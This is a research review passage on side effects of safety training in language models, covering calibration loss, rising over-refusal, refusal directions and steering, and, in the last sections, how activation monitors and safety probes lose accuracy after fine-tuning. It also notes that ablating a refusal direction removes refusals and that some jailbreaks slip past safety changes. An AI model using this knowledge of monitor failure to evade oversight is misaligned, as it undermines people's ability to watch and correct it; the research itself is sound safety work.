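Calibration error rises steadily from the start, but the safety score doesn't move until after the halfway point, and about two-thirds of its gain comes in the last tenth of the path. This is the reverse of what the minimum-effective-intervention principle assumes. A developer who stopped halfway would incur about half of the calibration damage without any measurable gain in safety. Going past the tuned model to $\lambda = 2$ raised ECE to 0.67 and lowered accuracy to 11.6%.

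The pattern differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, ECE stayed between about 0.05 and 0.06 up to $\lambda = 0.9$, then jumped to 0.19 in the tuned model. In Qwen2.5-7B, ECE rose gradually to 0.28 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and then to 0.45 in the tuned model. Qwen's ToxiGen score stayed slightly below the base model's 60.3% up to $\lambda = 0.9$, then rose to 82.8% in the tuned model. Those slightly lower scores are an exception to Hu and colleagues' statement that no blended model is less safe than its base model.

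The safety evidence is limited. It comes from two tests, ToxiGen and WMDP (which tests hazardous knowledge), and neither measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. WMDP scores changed by only a few points along the path, and the sudden jump in ToxiGen scores at the end might come from a difference in how the researchers prompted the blended and tuned models. A blend also differs from a model that received less training, because training need not follow a straight line between the two sets of weights.

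### Longer training

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning damaged calibration more the longer it lasted, and that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced the damage. Three epochs of RLHF after instruction tuning did no significant further damage.

*The Alignment Paradox* has the most detailed curve, from a "stress test" in which Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained with DPO for ten epochs on general preference data.

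| Epochs of DPO | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |

The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so one epoch added very few. Most of the damage came from repeating the same data. Falling accuracy accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.13 rise in ECE, and rising confidence accounts for the rest. The trend is more reliable than the exact values, since another table in the paper gives the ECE after one epoch as 0.378 instead of 0.282.

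Another test used the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning. These counts make the change look larger than it is, because the model also gave many more correct answers with high confidence. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from about 4% in the base model to 13% in the final one.

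Reinforcement learning on mathematics has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct final answers. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Preference collapse and other explanations

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A model that matched them would give A 70% of the probability it assigns to the pair. Preference training tends to push A's share well above that, perhaps to 99%. In symbols, for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

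$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Their reliability plots do show overconfident models, but they didn't vary the degree of collapse, so their explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

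Collapse might worsen with more training because the DPO loss keeps pushing the preferred and rejected answers further apart. Let $\Delta$ be how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers has grown since the starting model. The push to widen this gap has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which falls from $0.5\beta$ when $\Delta$ is zero to about $0.018\beta$ when $\beta\Delta$ is 4, but never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues tested this by capping $\Delta$ in the Mistral experiment. After eight epochs, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for standard DPO. The capped version's ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.332, so unlimited margins can't be the whole explanation.

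Ma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward drives the model to put all its probability on a single correct answer. They offer a proof, but its conclusion is too strong, because a model that spreads its probability over several correct answers earns the same reward. Still, the reward does nothing to preserve that spread. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) investigates RLHF's reward models as a cause of overconfidence and proposes calibrating their scores.

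It is unclear how far any of this applies to safety training. When someone asks for instructions for making a bomb, almost everyone may prefer a refusal, so a model that is nearly certain to refuse would match human preferences and would not have collapsed in Xiao and colleagues' sense. Training on refusals can also make memorised refusals very predictable (low perplexity), but certainty about the wording of a refusal is different from certainty about a fact. Only an experiment can show whether this certainty spreads to factual questions.

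### Training for calibration

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is calibration-aware fine-tuning, which continues training on questions with known answers. They argue that a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy if its accuracy is below a certain threshold, and that most preference-trained models are below it. For those models, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct answers is enough. Training that pushes accuracy above the threshold forces a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, so they add a penalty for calibration error.

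The researchers trained four models on 3,000 questions. On new questions from the same sources, the simpler version of the method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 and slightly raised accuracy. The version with the penalty raised one Llama model's accuracy from 62% to 83% but reduced its ECE only from 0.20 to 0.09. The models' general answers were still about as good after training, but that comparison didn't cover refusals of harmful requests.

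A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on these results. It retested calibration-aware fine-tuning on the same four model families with different training settings. After fine-tuning, ECE was about 0.24 in all four, even when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

A new method, CALM, trains the model on correct answers while adjusting the scale of its output scores to make its predictions less concentrated. After training on general instructions, CALM lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions in all four models, including from 0.178 to 0.105 in Llama. In Mistral-7B, ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between random seeds.

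Other recent work suggests that the type of training matters as much as its length. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning but worse calibration after DPO and reinforcement learning. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reduced the damage from instruction tuning with label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, with little loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues had their model state its confidence after its reasoning and rewarded that statement separately from the answer. ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy matched ordinary reinforcement learning.

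Training can damage a model's confidence estimates in ways that ECE doesn't measure. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration made the models' average confidence more accurate, which improved ECE, but they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training went on, which lowered AUROC. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning can have poorly calibrated confidence before its chain of thought and very useful confidence after it, so one measurement at the end can miss a change.

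### The missing safety-only curve

All these experiments change either all of post-training or a part that isn't specific to safety. Safety data can be a small share of post-training, as in the Olmo 3 mix, so most of the lost calibration could have other causes. *The Alignment Paradox* comes closest to testing safety training when it briefly reports that capping the margin also helped on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. But that dataset covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the safety preferences.

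*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration on refusals, but only refusals to answer questions with missing or contradictory information. The models' stated confidence was better calibrated when they refused, with an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.23 to 0.52, than when they answered, with an ECE of 0.41 to 0.58. The study did not compare different amounts of safety training.

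The models from Kim and Kim, *DataRx* or *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* already cover different amounts of safety training, so a calibration test on them would give a first curve of calibration against amount of training with little extra work. The result would not be conclusive, because any fine-tuning, not just safety training, might change a model's confidence.

A conclusive experiment would start from one instruction-tuned model with no safety training. Researchers would train copies of it on, say, 0, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 safety examples, with several random seeds for each amount. For every safety run, they would train a control on the same number of harmless examples of similar length, with the same learning rate and number of updates. The control run for over-refusal in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* served the same purpose.

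At each amount, the researchers would measure attack success and over-refusal, along with ECE, AUROC and average confidence on factual questions. They would need to use the same prompt format for every model, because the format alone can change the result substantially. They would also need to record the probabilities of the answer letters even when the model refuses. Otherwise, a model that learned to refuse difficult questions would appear better calibrated because it answered only the easy ones.

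Overconfidence would be a reason to limit safety training in particular only if calibration error rose faster with safety data than in the controls. If the error also kept rising after attack success had levelled off, it would be the kind of hidden side effect that the principle predicts.

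## What changes inside the model as safety training increases?

As the share of refusals in the training data grows, a model's internal representations move further from those of a model trained without refusals. In one experiment that measured this change at eleven proportions of safety data, over-refusal rose along with it. The experiment doesn't show that the internal change caused the over-refusal, and a large internal change can accompany either safer or less safe behaviour.

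### The FlowLens experiment

The most direct measurement comes from *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*. Its method, FlowLens, compares the main directions along which the residual stream varies in different models:

1. Run $N$ prompts through a model with $L$ layers and record the residual vector of each prompt's last token at every layer. Stack these vectors into a table with $N \times L$ rows.
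2. Subtract the average row and calculate the principal components. The first component is the direction along which the rows vary most, and each later one captures the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it.
3. Pick one component to compare. The researchers estimated that the data had about three dimensions (2.98), so they used the third component, $\mathbf{v}_3$.
4. Calculate the alignment score, $|\langle \mathbf{v}_3^{\text{model}}, \mathbf{v}_3^{\text{reference}} \rangle|$, which is the absolute cosine between the two models' third components. It is 1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.

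The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on instruction data and raised the share of safety examples from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, filling the rest of each mix with random general examples. They used the model trained without safety data as the reference and measured over-refusal with XSTest.

| Safety share | Alignment score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 74% |
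| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.82 | 86% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 70% | 0.83 | 81% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

A score of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, which is a moderate change, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to zero. More than half of the change in both measures had happened by a safety share of 40%.

The researchers blame repetitive refusals. In three safety datasets, only 5–15% of the two-word sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 21% in general data. They argue that the model memorises a few refusal templates and applies them too widely. In a separate comparison against a shared reference, a model trained only on safety data scored 0.84, while models trained on general data scored above 0.98. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always rotate this direction much.

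### How far to trust the curve

The over-refusal rate of 63% with no safety data is suspiciously high. The models in the Arabic study refused at most 28.8% of harmless prompts before safety training. FlowLens also defines its measure oddly, as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", and its later tables use the heading "False Refusal" for scores where higher is better. If higher were also better on the curve, the curve would show over-refusal falling. The abstract clearly treats the numbers as refusal rates, but the inconsistent labeling leaves some doubt.

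As the safety share rose from 50% to 70%, over-refusal fell by five points while the alignment score barely changed. The paper reports using three random seeds, but its table has no error bars, so this pattern could be noise or a real plateau.

The alignment score also has weaknesses. If the third and fourth components capture almost equal amounts of variation, a small change in the model can swap their order and make the score drop sharply, even though the model still uses nearly the same set of directions. The researchers also point out that rotating the whole residual space doesn't change what a model computes if its layers are rotated to match. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anything stopped working.

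Across the eleven models, the correlation between alignment and over-refusal is about −0.94. This is weak evidence of causation, because any two quantities that change fairly steadily with the safety share would correlate strongly. General data also shrank as safety data grew, and that loss could have caused both changes. The curve covers only a 1-billion-parameter model and includes no attack success rates, so it can't show whether the representations kept changing after safety had levelled off.

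### Does changing the geometry change refusals?

To establish a cause, researchers need to change the geometry and see whether refusals change too. The same study tried this with Variance Concentration Loss (VCL), an extra term in the training loss:

$$\text{VCL} = -\,\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_d}$$

Here $s_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal component of the residual vectors in a training batch, and $d$ is the number of components. The fraction is the share of total variance along the top $k$ components.

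The abstract describes VCL as a penalty on concentrated variance, but the formula rewards concentration. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the top component holds 60% of the variance. The loss is −0.6. If the share rises to 80%, the loss falls to −0.8, so training favours more concentration. The section that introduces the formula also describes concentration as the aim. The paper therefore presents concentrated variance as both the cause of over-refusal and the way to fix it.

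The reported benefits are large. The table below assumes that a model's over-refusal score, where higher is better, is the share of harmless prompts it answered.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary training | 51% | 76% | 42% |
| 1B, with VCL | 86% | 87% | 42% |
| 8B, ordinary training | 56% | 80% | 66% |
| 8B, with VCL | 89% | 90% | 65% |

Scores on the safety tests also rose, so the models didn't simply refuse less of everything. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed the training pressure on the geometry. But they don't report alignment scores for the VCL models, so it is unclear whether VCL reversed the rotation they had measured. An extra loss term could also reduce over-refusal by slowing the memorisation of refusal templates, regardless of its effect on the geometry.

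A stronger test would compare models trained on 40% safety data with VCL, without it, and with a control penalty of similar strength on unrelated directions. If only VCL restored both the alignment score and the answers to harmless prompts, the causal explanation would be much more convincing.

### Small weight changes with large effects

Jain and colleagues found a much more selective change. They trained small models on an artificial language in which the task and subject together determine whether a request is unsafe, much as "design" becomes harmful when paired with "bomb" instead of "cycle". They then examined $\Delta W$, the change that safety fine-tuning made to a layer's weights.

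Safety training changed the weights only slightly. The change had almost no effect on safe inputs, but on unsafe inputs it pushed activations in directions that the original weights could hardly produce, separating them from the activations for safe inputs.

A simple example shows how a small change can do this. Suppose $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that preserves the length of every vector, and training adds $\Delta W = \mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ have length 1. Measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, $\Delta W$ is 64 times smaller than $W$, or about 1.6% of its size. For an activation $\mathbf{a}$, the added output is:

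$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{a} = (\mathbf{v}^\top \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}$$

The added output is as large as the layer's original output when $\mathbf{a}$ points along $\mathbf{v}$, and zero when $\mathbf{a}$ is at right angles to $\mathbf{v}$. Later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so one small edit can redirect the whole reply. The edit can also affect harmless prompts. A harmless prompt whose activation has a cosine of 0.7 with $\mathbf{v}$ receives 70% of the effect, which resembles the role of kernel similarity in over-refusal.

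The same selectivity lets some jailbreaks through. Jailbreaks that succeeded in the artificial language produced activations like those of safe inputs, so the safety change hardly acted on them.

Jain and colleagues also found concentrated variance, but in their experiments it accompanied successful safety training. As training progressed, one direction came to account for about 62% of the total variance in activations for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. A model that gives almost the same refusal to every harmful request can do so without representing those requests in very different ways, so concentration is only worrying if it spreads to harmless prompts.

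Safety fine-tuning also affected harmless inputs, making the models' outputs more sensitive to small changes in them, even as it made outputs less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. An ordinary accuracy test might miss this change, although the researchers didn't show that it did any harm.

The artificial setting probably makes the effects of safety training look more clear-cut than they are. Jain and colleagues trained their models to carry out safe requests during safety fine-tuning, which favours leaving the processing of those inputs unchanged. They found similar clusters in real Llama models, but they were comparing pre-trained models with chat versions, which had been through much more than safety training. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) studied five Llama and Qwen models and found no such clean separation. The directions that amplified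 safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour, and safe and unsafe prompts activated overlapping representations.

### Turning refusal up without training

Researchers can also increase refusal in a finished model by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs: $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{r}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual vector, $\mathbf{r}$ is a refusal direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Because the weights stay the same, this isolates the effect of moving the activations further along $\mathbf{r}$.

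In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. They tested each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the 11 directions.

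| Steering strength | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 23.5% | 85.4% |
| 30 | 96.2% | 55.2% | 70.5% |
| 60 | 98.7% | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 97.2% | 51.2% |

The lowest strength tested was the most selective. Raising the strength from 10 to 60 stopped fewer than five more harmful prompts per hundred but made the model refuse 62 more harmless ones. Training on refusals alone produced a similar pattern in the Arabic study, where Qwen2.5-7B first became more selective and then simply refused more.

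The height of the peak is less reliable than the decline after it. The unsteered model had got half of the test prompts wrong, so almost any disturbance might correct some of those errors. This could explain why, oddly, a push towards refusal halved the refusal of harmless prompts. When the researchers built directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, accuracy in Gemma never exceeded 64% and still fell to between 50% and 56% at the highest strength. In Llama-3-8B, reported accuracy peaked at strengths of 0.75 to 1.0, but those values don't match the refusal rates in the same table.

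The 11 directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet they produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and also refusing harmless ones. They differed mainly in how they made the model word its refusals. One direction made the model explain that it was only a text-based AI, while another made it call the request illegal. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act like a single control for refusal.

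If safety training strengthened the same mechanism, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests would also make it refuse for unrelated reasons. Steering can't show whether this happens, because it adds the same vector to the model's activations for every prompt, while training can teach a model to respond differently to different prompts.

### Attention heads shared by refusal and hallucination

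Refusal may also share components with factual accuracy. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a small add-on to give false answers and used it to find a direction for hallucination, the production of false statements. Steering the model in the opposite direction made it more truthful.

| Steering coefficient | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
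|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Safety barely changed until the steering coefficient passed −2, then collapsed. General damage from strong steering seems unlikely to explain this, because accuracy kept improving. Measuring side effects at only one or two steering strengths is therefore risky, as a test that stopped at −2 would have missed nearly all of the effect.

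To find the components involved, the researchers turned to attention heads, which move information between tokens. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of each answer dropped. For a true answer and a false one, a head's influence was:

$$C = \text{drop}_{\text{false}} - \text{drop}_{\text{true}}$$

A positive value means the head supports the false answer. The researchers made a similar comparison of refusals with harmful answers to identify the heads that support refusal. Many heads appeared in both groups. When the researchers suppressed the 20 strongest shared heads and strengthened heads that didn't support refusal, attacks succeeded substantially more often.

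Making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals. The more important question for safety training is whether strengthening refusals makes a model less truthful, and the evidence for that is thin. Steering one step towards hallucination lowered both accuracy and attack success on AdvBench, but attack success was already below 1%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that aggressive alignment suppresses factual knowledge. However, these experiments didn't vary the amount of safety training.

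### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The clearest causal evidence that fine-tuning can leave a harmful trace inside a model comes from training unrelated to refusals. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

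An AI agent given information extracted from the average difference identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without this information did so for 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the models.

The researchers then tested whether the trace affected performance. In three models trained on false facts, they replaced the part of each model's activations that lay along the trace with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their training data. The Qwen and Llama models became better at predicting unrelated text, so the trace had been making those predictions worse. Gemma became slightly worse at predicting unrelated text, but the effect was no larger than that of a control.

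More varied training data left a smaller trace. Adding one general text for every ten training examples reduced the trace substantially, and adding two for every training example brought steered outputs close to normal. Using fewer training examples also reduced the trace. Both changes could make the model learn the intended facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

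Training only on short, similar refusals is narrow in much the same way, so it might leave a similar trace. Mixing a small share of safety data into a broad dataset probably would not. Minder and colleagues' test would suit safety-trained models well, but none of the 33 models was trained for safety in that study.

### When an internal change counts as damage

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, show why the size of an internal change is a poor measure of damage. They trained models on coding, then German summaries, then science questions. Some runs also included 500 safety examples (350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones). One method trained the model on written refusals and answers to these prompts. Another, distillation, trained it to match the original model's outputs on them.

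The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. Similarity is the cosine between the refusal directions of the trained and original models.

| Training | Similarity | Attack success | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and written safety replies | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% |
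| Tasks and both methods | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Training on the tasks alone made the model less safe, while adding written safety replies made it much safer, yet both rotated the refusal direction by almost the same angle. Using both safety methods barely rotated the direction but increased over-refusal by more than 47 points. A monitor that raised an alarm only when the direction moved would have missed this increase.

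*RefusalGuard* (2026) provides more favourable evidence for preserving geometry. It links the loss of refusals during fine-tuning to drift in the internal structure behind them, and its method for protecting that structure kept models safer. The two results are compatible if preserving the geometry mostly preserves the original model's behaviour, which helps when that model is safe. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model originally complied with about half of the harmful requests, and distillation largely kept that fault.

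Safety training can also change how a model produces refusals internally without making it refuse less. In the original Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals of harmful prompts. After training with written safety replies, the model refused essentially all of these prompts, but removing its own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals, so they had come to depend on something else. This would matter to anyone who uses that direction to monitor or control the model, but it isn't evidence that the model lost an ability.

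Researchers can reasonably call an internal change damage, whatever its size, only if the model has become worse at something the training was not meant to change and reversing the internal change at least partly restores performance. To attribute the damage to safety training in particular, they would also need to compare the model with a control that received the same amount of other fine-tuning.

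By this standard, the change that Jain and colleagues found in how models process unsafe inputs is mostly the intended effect of training. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in Qwen and Llama models count as damage, since removing them improved predictions on unrelated text. If the over-refusal figures in FlowLens mean what they appear to mean, the rotation it measured accompanies a loss, but nobody has shown that reversing the rotation helps.

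Researchers could settle this by applying Minder and colleagues' replacement method to the model trained on 40% safety data. They would replace the rotated part of its activations with the values from the model trained without safety data, then measure over-refusal, attack success and performance on ordinary text. If the model answered more harmless prompts and still refused harmful ones, the rotation would count as damage. If both kinds of refusal fell, the rotation would be part of how the model refuses in general, and removing it would undo the safety training.

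## Does safety training weaken the signs of internal conflict that monitors read?

After some kinds of safety training, a reasoning model changes direction less often in its written reasoning. Even a short round of training can make a monitor built for an earlier version of the model less accurate. The information that monitor used usually survives, though, and a new monitor can read it. Most of the relevant experiments don't vary the amount of safety training, so they can't show whether these signs keep weakening as training continues.

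### Three measures of conflict

A conflict signal is measurable evidence that a model represents considerations against what it is about to do. It is unrelated to gradient conflict between training objectives. Researchers look for it in three ways, and the results don't always agree.

- **A mismatch between activations and words.** If a probe reads a request as harmful while the model answers it, the model has information that isn't controlling its reply.
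- **A change of stance in the reasoning trace**, or chain of thought. A trace might start by planning to help and then raise a safety concern.
- **Uncertainty over the next token.** A model that spreads its probability over many tokens may be close to both refusing and complying, although it may just have many ways to word the same answer.

All three measures depend on the model representing some objection. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes for internal conflict find nothing in a model that represents its harmful behaviour as right. Similarly, a model that has learned a false claim as fact can repeat it without any mismatch between what it states and what it represents as true. A weaker conflict signal after safety training could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that it no longer represents the objection, and only a separate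 test of behaviour can distinguish the two.

### The first token predicts the decision

The most detailed study of safety reasoning is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026). It tested four open reasoning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

The researchers then trained a probe to predict that outcome from the model's activations at the first token of the trace. Its AUROC for telling refusals from compliant answers was between 0.84 and 0.95, even though the model had not yet written any visible reasoning. A classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance.

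An early decision is fine when a request is plainly harmful or harmless, but in doubtful cases later reasoning should still be able to change the outcome. Later reasoning rarely changed it. The researchers cut traces off after 20% of their length and generated eight answers from each fragment. The answers varied about as much as they would if 95% of those from each fragment had the same outcome. Switching reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Where the outcome did change, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts.

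### Counting changes of stance

Ri and colleagues also looked for signs of deliberation in the text. Each model wrote four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three commercial language models then labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. All three agreed on 64% of sentences, so the counts for each label are approximate.

A stance change is a move from one leaning to the other. To test whether it affected the answer, the researchers cut the trace off at two points, before and after the change, then generated 100 answers from each version and compared the refusal rates.

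Only 15–34% of traces contained a stance change, and 71–92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The changes that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. With 100 answers per version, the test would often miss a shift of less than about 14 percentage points when the answers were split almost evenly, so some of the other changes may have had a small effect.

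### What six training methods did

The study then applied six safety-training methods to each model. STAR-1 and R1-ACT train on small sets of safety reasoning examples. SafeKey adds training on the sentence where the reasoning turns towards a safe answer. ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe reasoning traces, and STAIR combines structured safety reasoning with preference training on the model's own outputs. RAPO rewards safety analysis that matches the risk of the prompt.

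The table shows attack success and over-refusal for two of the models. The harmful prompts were deliberately difficult, and most were jailbreaks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal | GPT-OSS-20B, attack success | GPT-OSS-20B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 71.0% | 19.4% |
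| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 44.0% | 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 26.4% | 68.6% |

Every method made Qwen3-8B safer and much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B started out far more cautious. STAR-1, which had made other reasoning models much safer, nearly tripled the attack success rate on GPT-OSS-20B while cutting over-refusal by two-thirds. R1-ACT and RAPO raised both rates. No method lowered both rates in any of the four models.

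The effect on conflict signals depended on whether the model learned from its own reasoning traces or from outside ones. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, left the decision about as readable at the first token as before but reduced stance changes, including those that affected the answer. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use outside traces, lowered the first-token AUROC by 0.11 and reduced stance changes overall, but largely preserved those that affected the answer.

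A lower AUROC might reflect an improvement rather than damage if the model settled its decision later in the trace, because the first token would then predict that decision less well. But in that case more stance changes should have affected the answer, and the study found no consistent increase in such changes.

The source of the traces may not explain the difference either, because the training methods also differ. STAR-1 adjusts all the model's weights over five passes through 1,000 examples. ThinkSafe makes one pass, uses LoRA and penalises divergence from the original model. STAIR starts with 20,000 examples and adds three rounds of preference training.

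### Lost deliberation or quicker decisions?

Attack success and over-refusal never both fell. Both should have fallen if models were changing stance less often because they had learned to reach the right decision sooner.

Ri and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training when they inserted a five-word safety reminder at the start of Phi-4-Reasoning's traces. Stance changes fell by 82% and attack success fell from 47.3% to 31.9%, but over-refusal rose from 38.5% to 71.9%. The reminder most likely reduced stance changes by pushing the reasoning towards refusal from the start.

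The four models also did little effective deliberation before any of these methods were applied. They averaged between 0.32 and 1.43 stance changes per trace, and only 0.09 to 0.19 of those affected the answer. The methods mostly changed how readily the models refused, though some also slightly reduced useful reconsideration.

These comparisons measure models only before and after fixed training recipes, so they can't show whether stance changes disappear in the first few updates or fade slowly. Average rates also can't show whether decisions got better or worse on the particular prompts that lost a stance change.

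### Monitors built before the training

When a probe stops working after training, the information it read may have vanished or moved to a different direction in the activations. To distinguish these cases, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two chat models and retested them after various updates. LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, did so in about 2%.

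Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updates had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. How well the old probes held up depended on what they were trained to detect. Performance fell by 0.05 or more in only 8% of tests across all the updates for probes trained on XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 36% for general harmfulness probes. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found clear deterioration in XSTest probes after small rounds of refusal training, so their stability may not be general.

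In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) report a rare experiment with several amounts of training. They built a harm probe for the base model Mistral-7B and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the model for 25, 100 or 400 steps without changing the probe or threshold.

After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate was typically off target by a factor of about 10 across the model's layers. The factor was about 5 after 100 steps and between 5 and 8 after 400. The same numbers of training steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave factors of only 1.4 to 1.6. Training on a second safety dataset produced the same early peak, but its conversations included some of the test prompts.

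Despite these false alarms, average AUROC fell by less than 0.05 in every run. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but many harmless prompts now scored above the threshold. A developer who checked only AUROC would miss the false alarms.

In this experiment, the smallest amount of safety training did the most damage, which contradicts the idea that side effects keep growing as training continues. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average activation for harmless prompts had also moved about twice as far after 25 steps as after 100 or 400. The experiment covers one model and one random seed, but it does not support the assumption that light training leaves a monitor intact.

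### Training with probes

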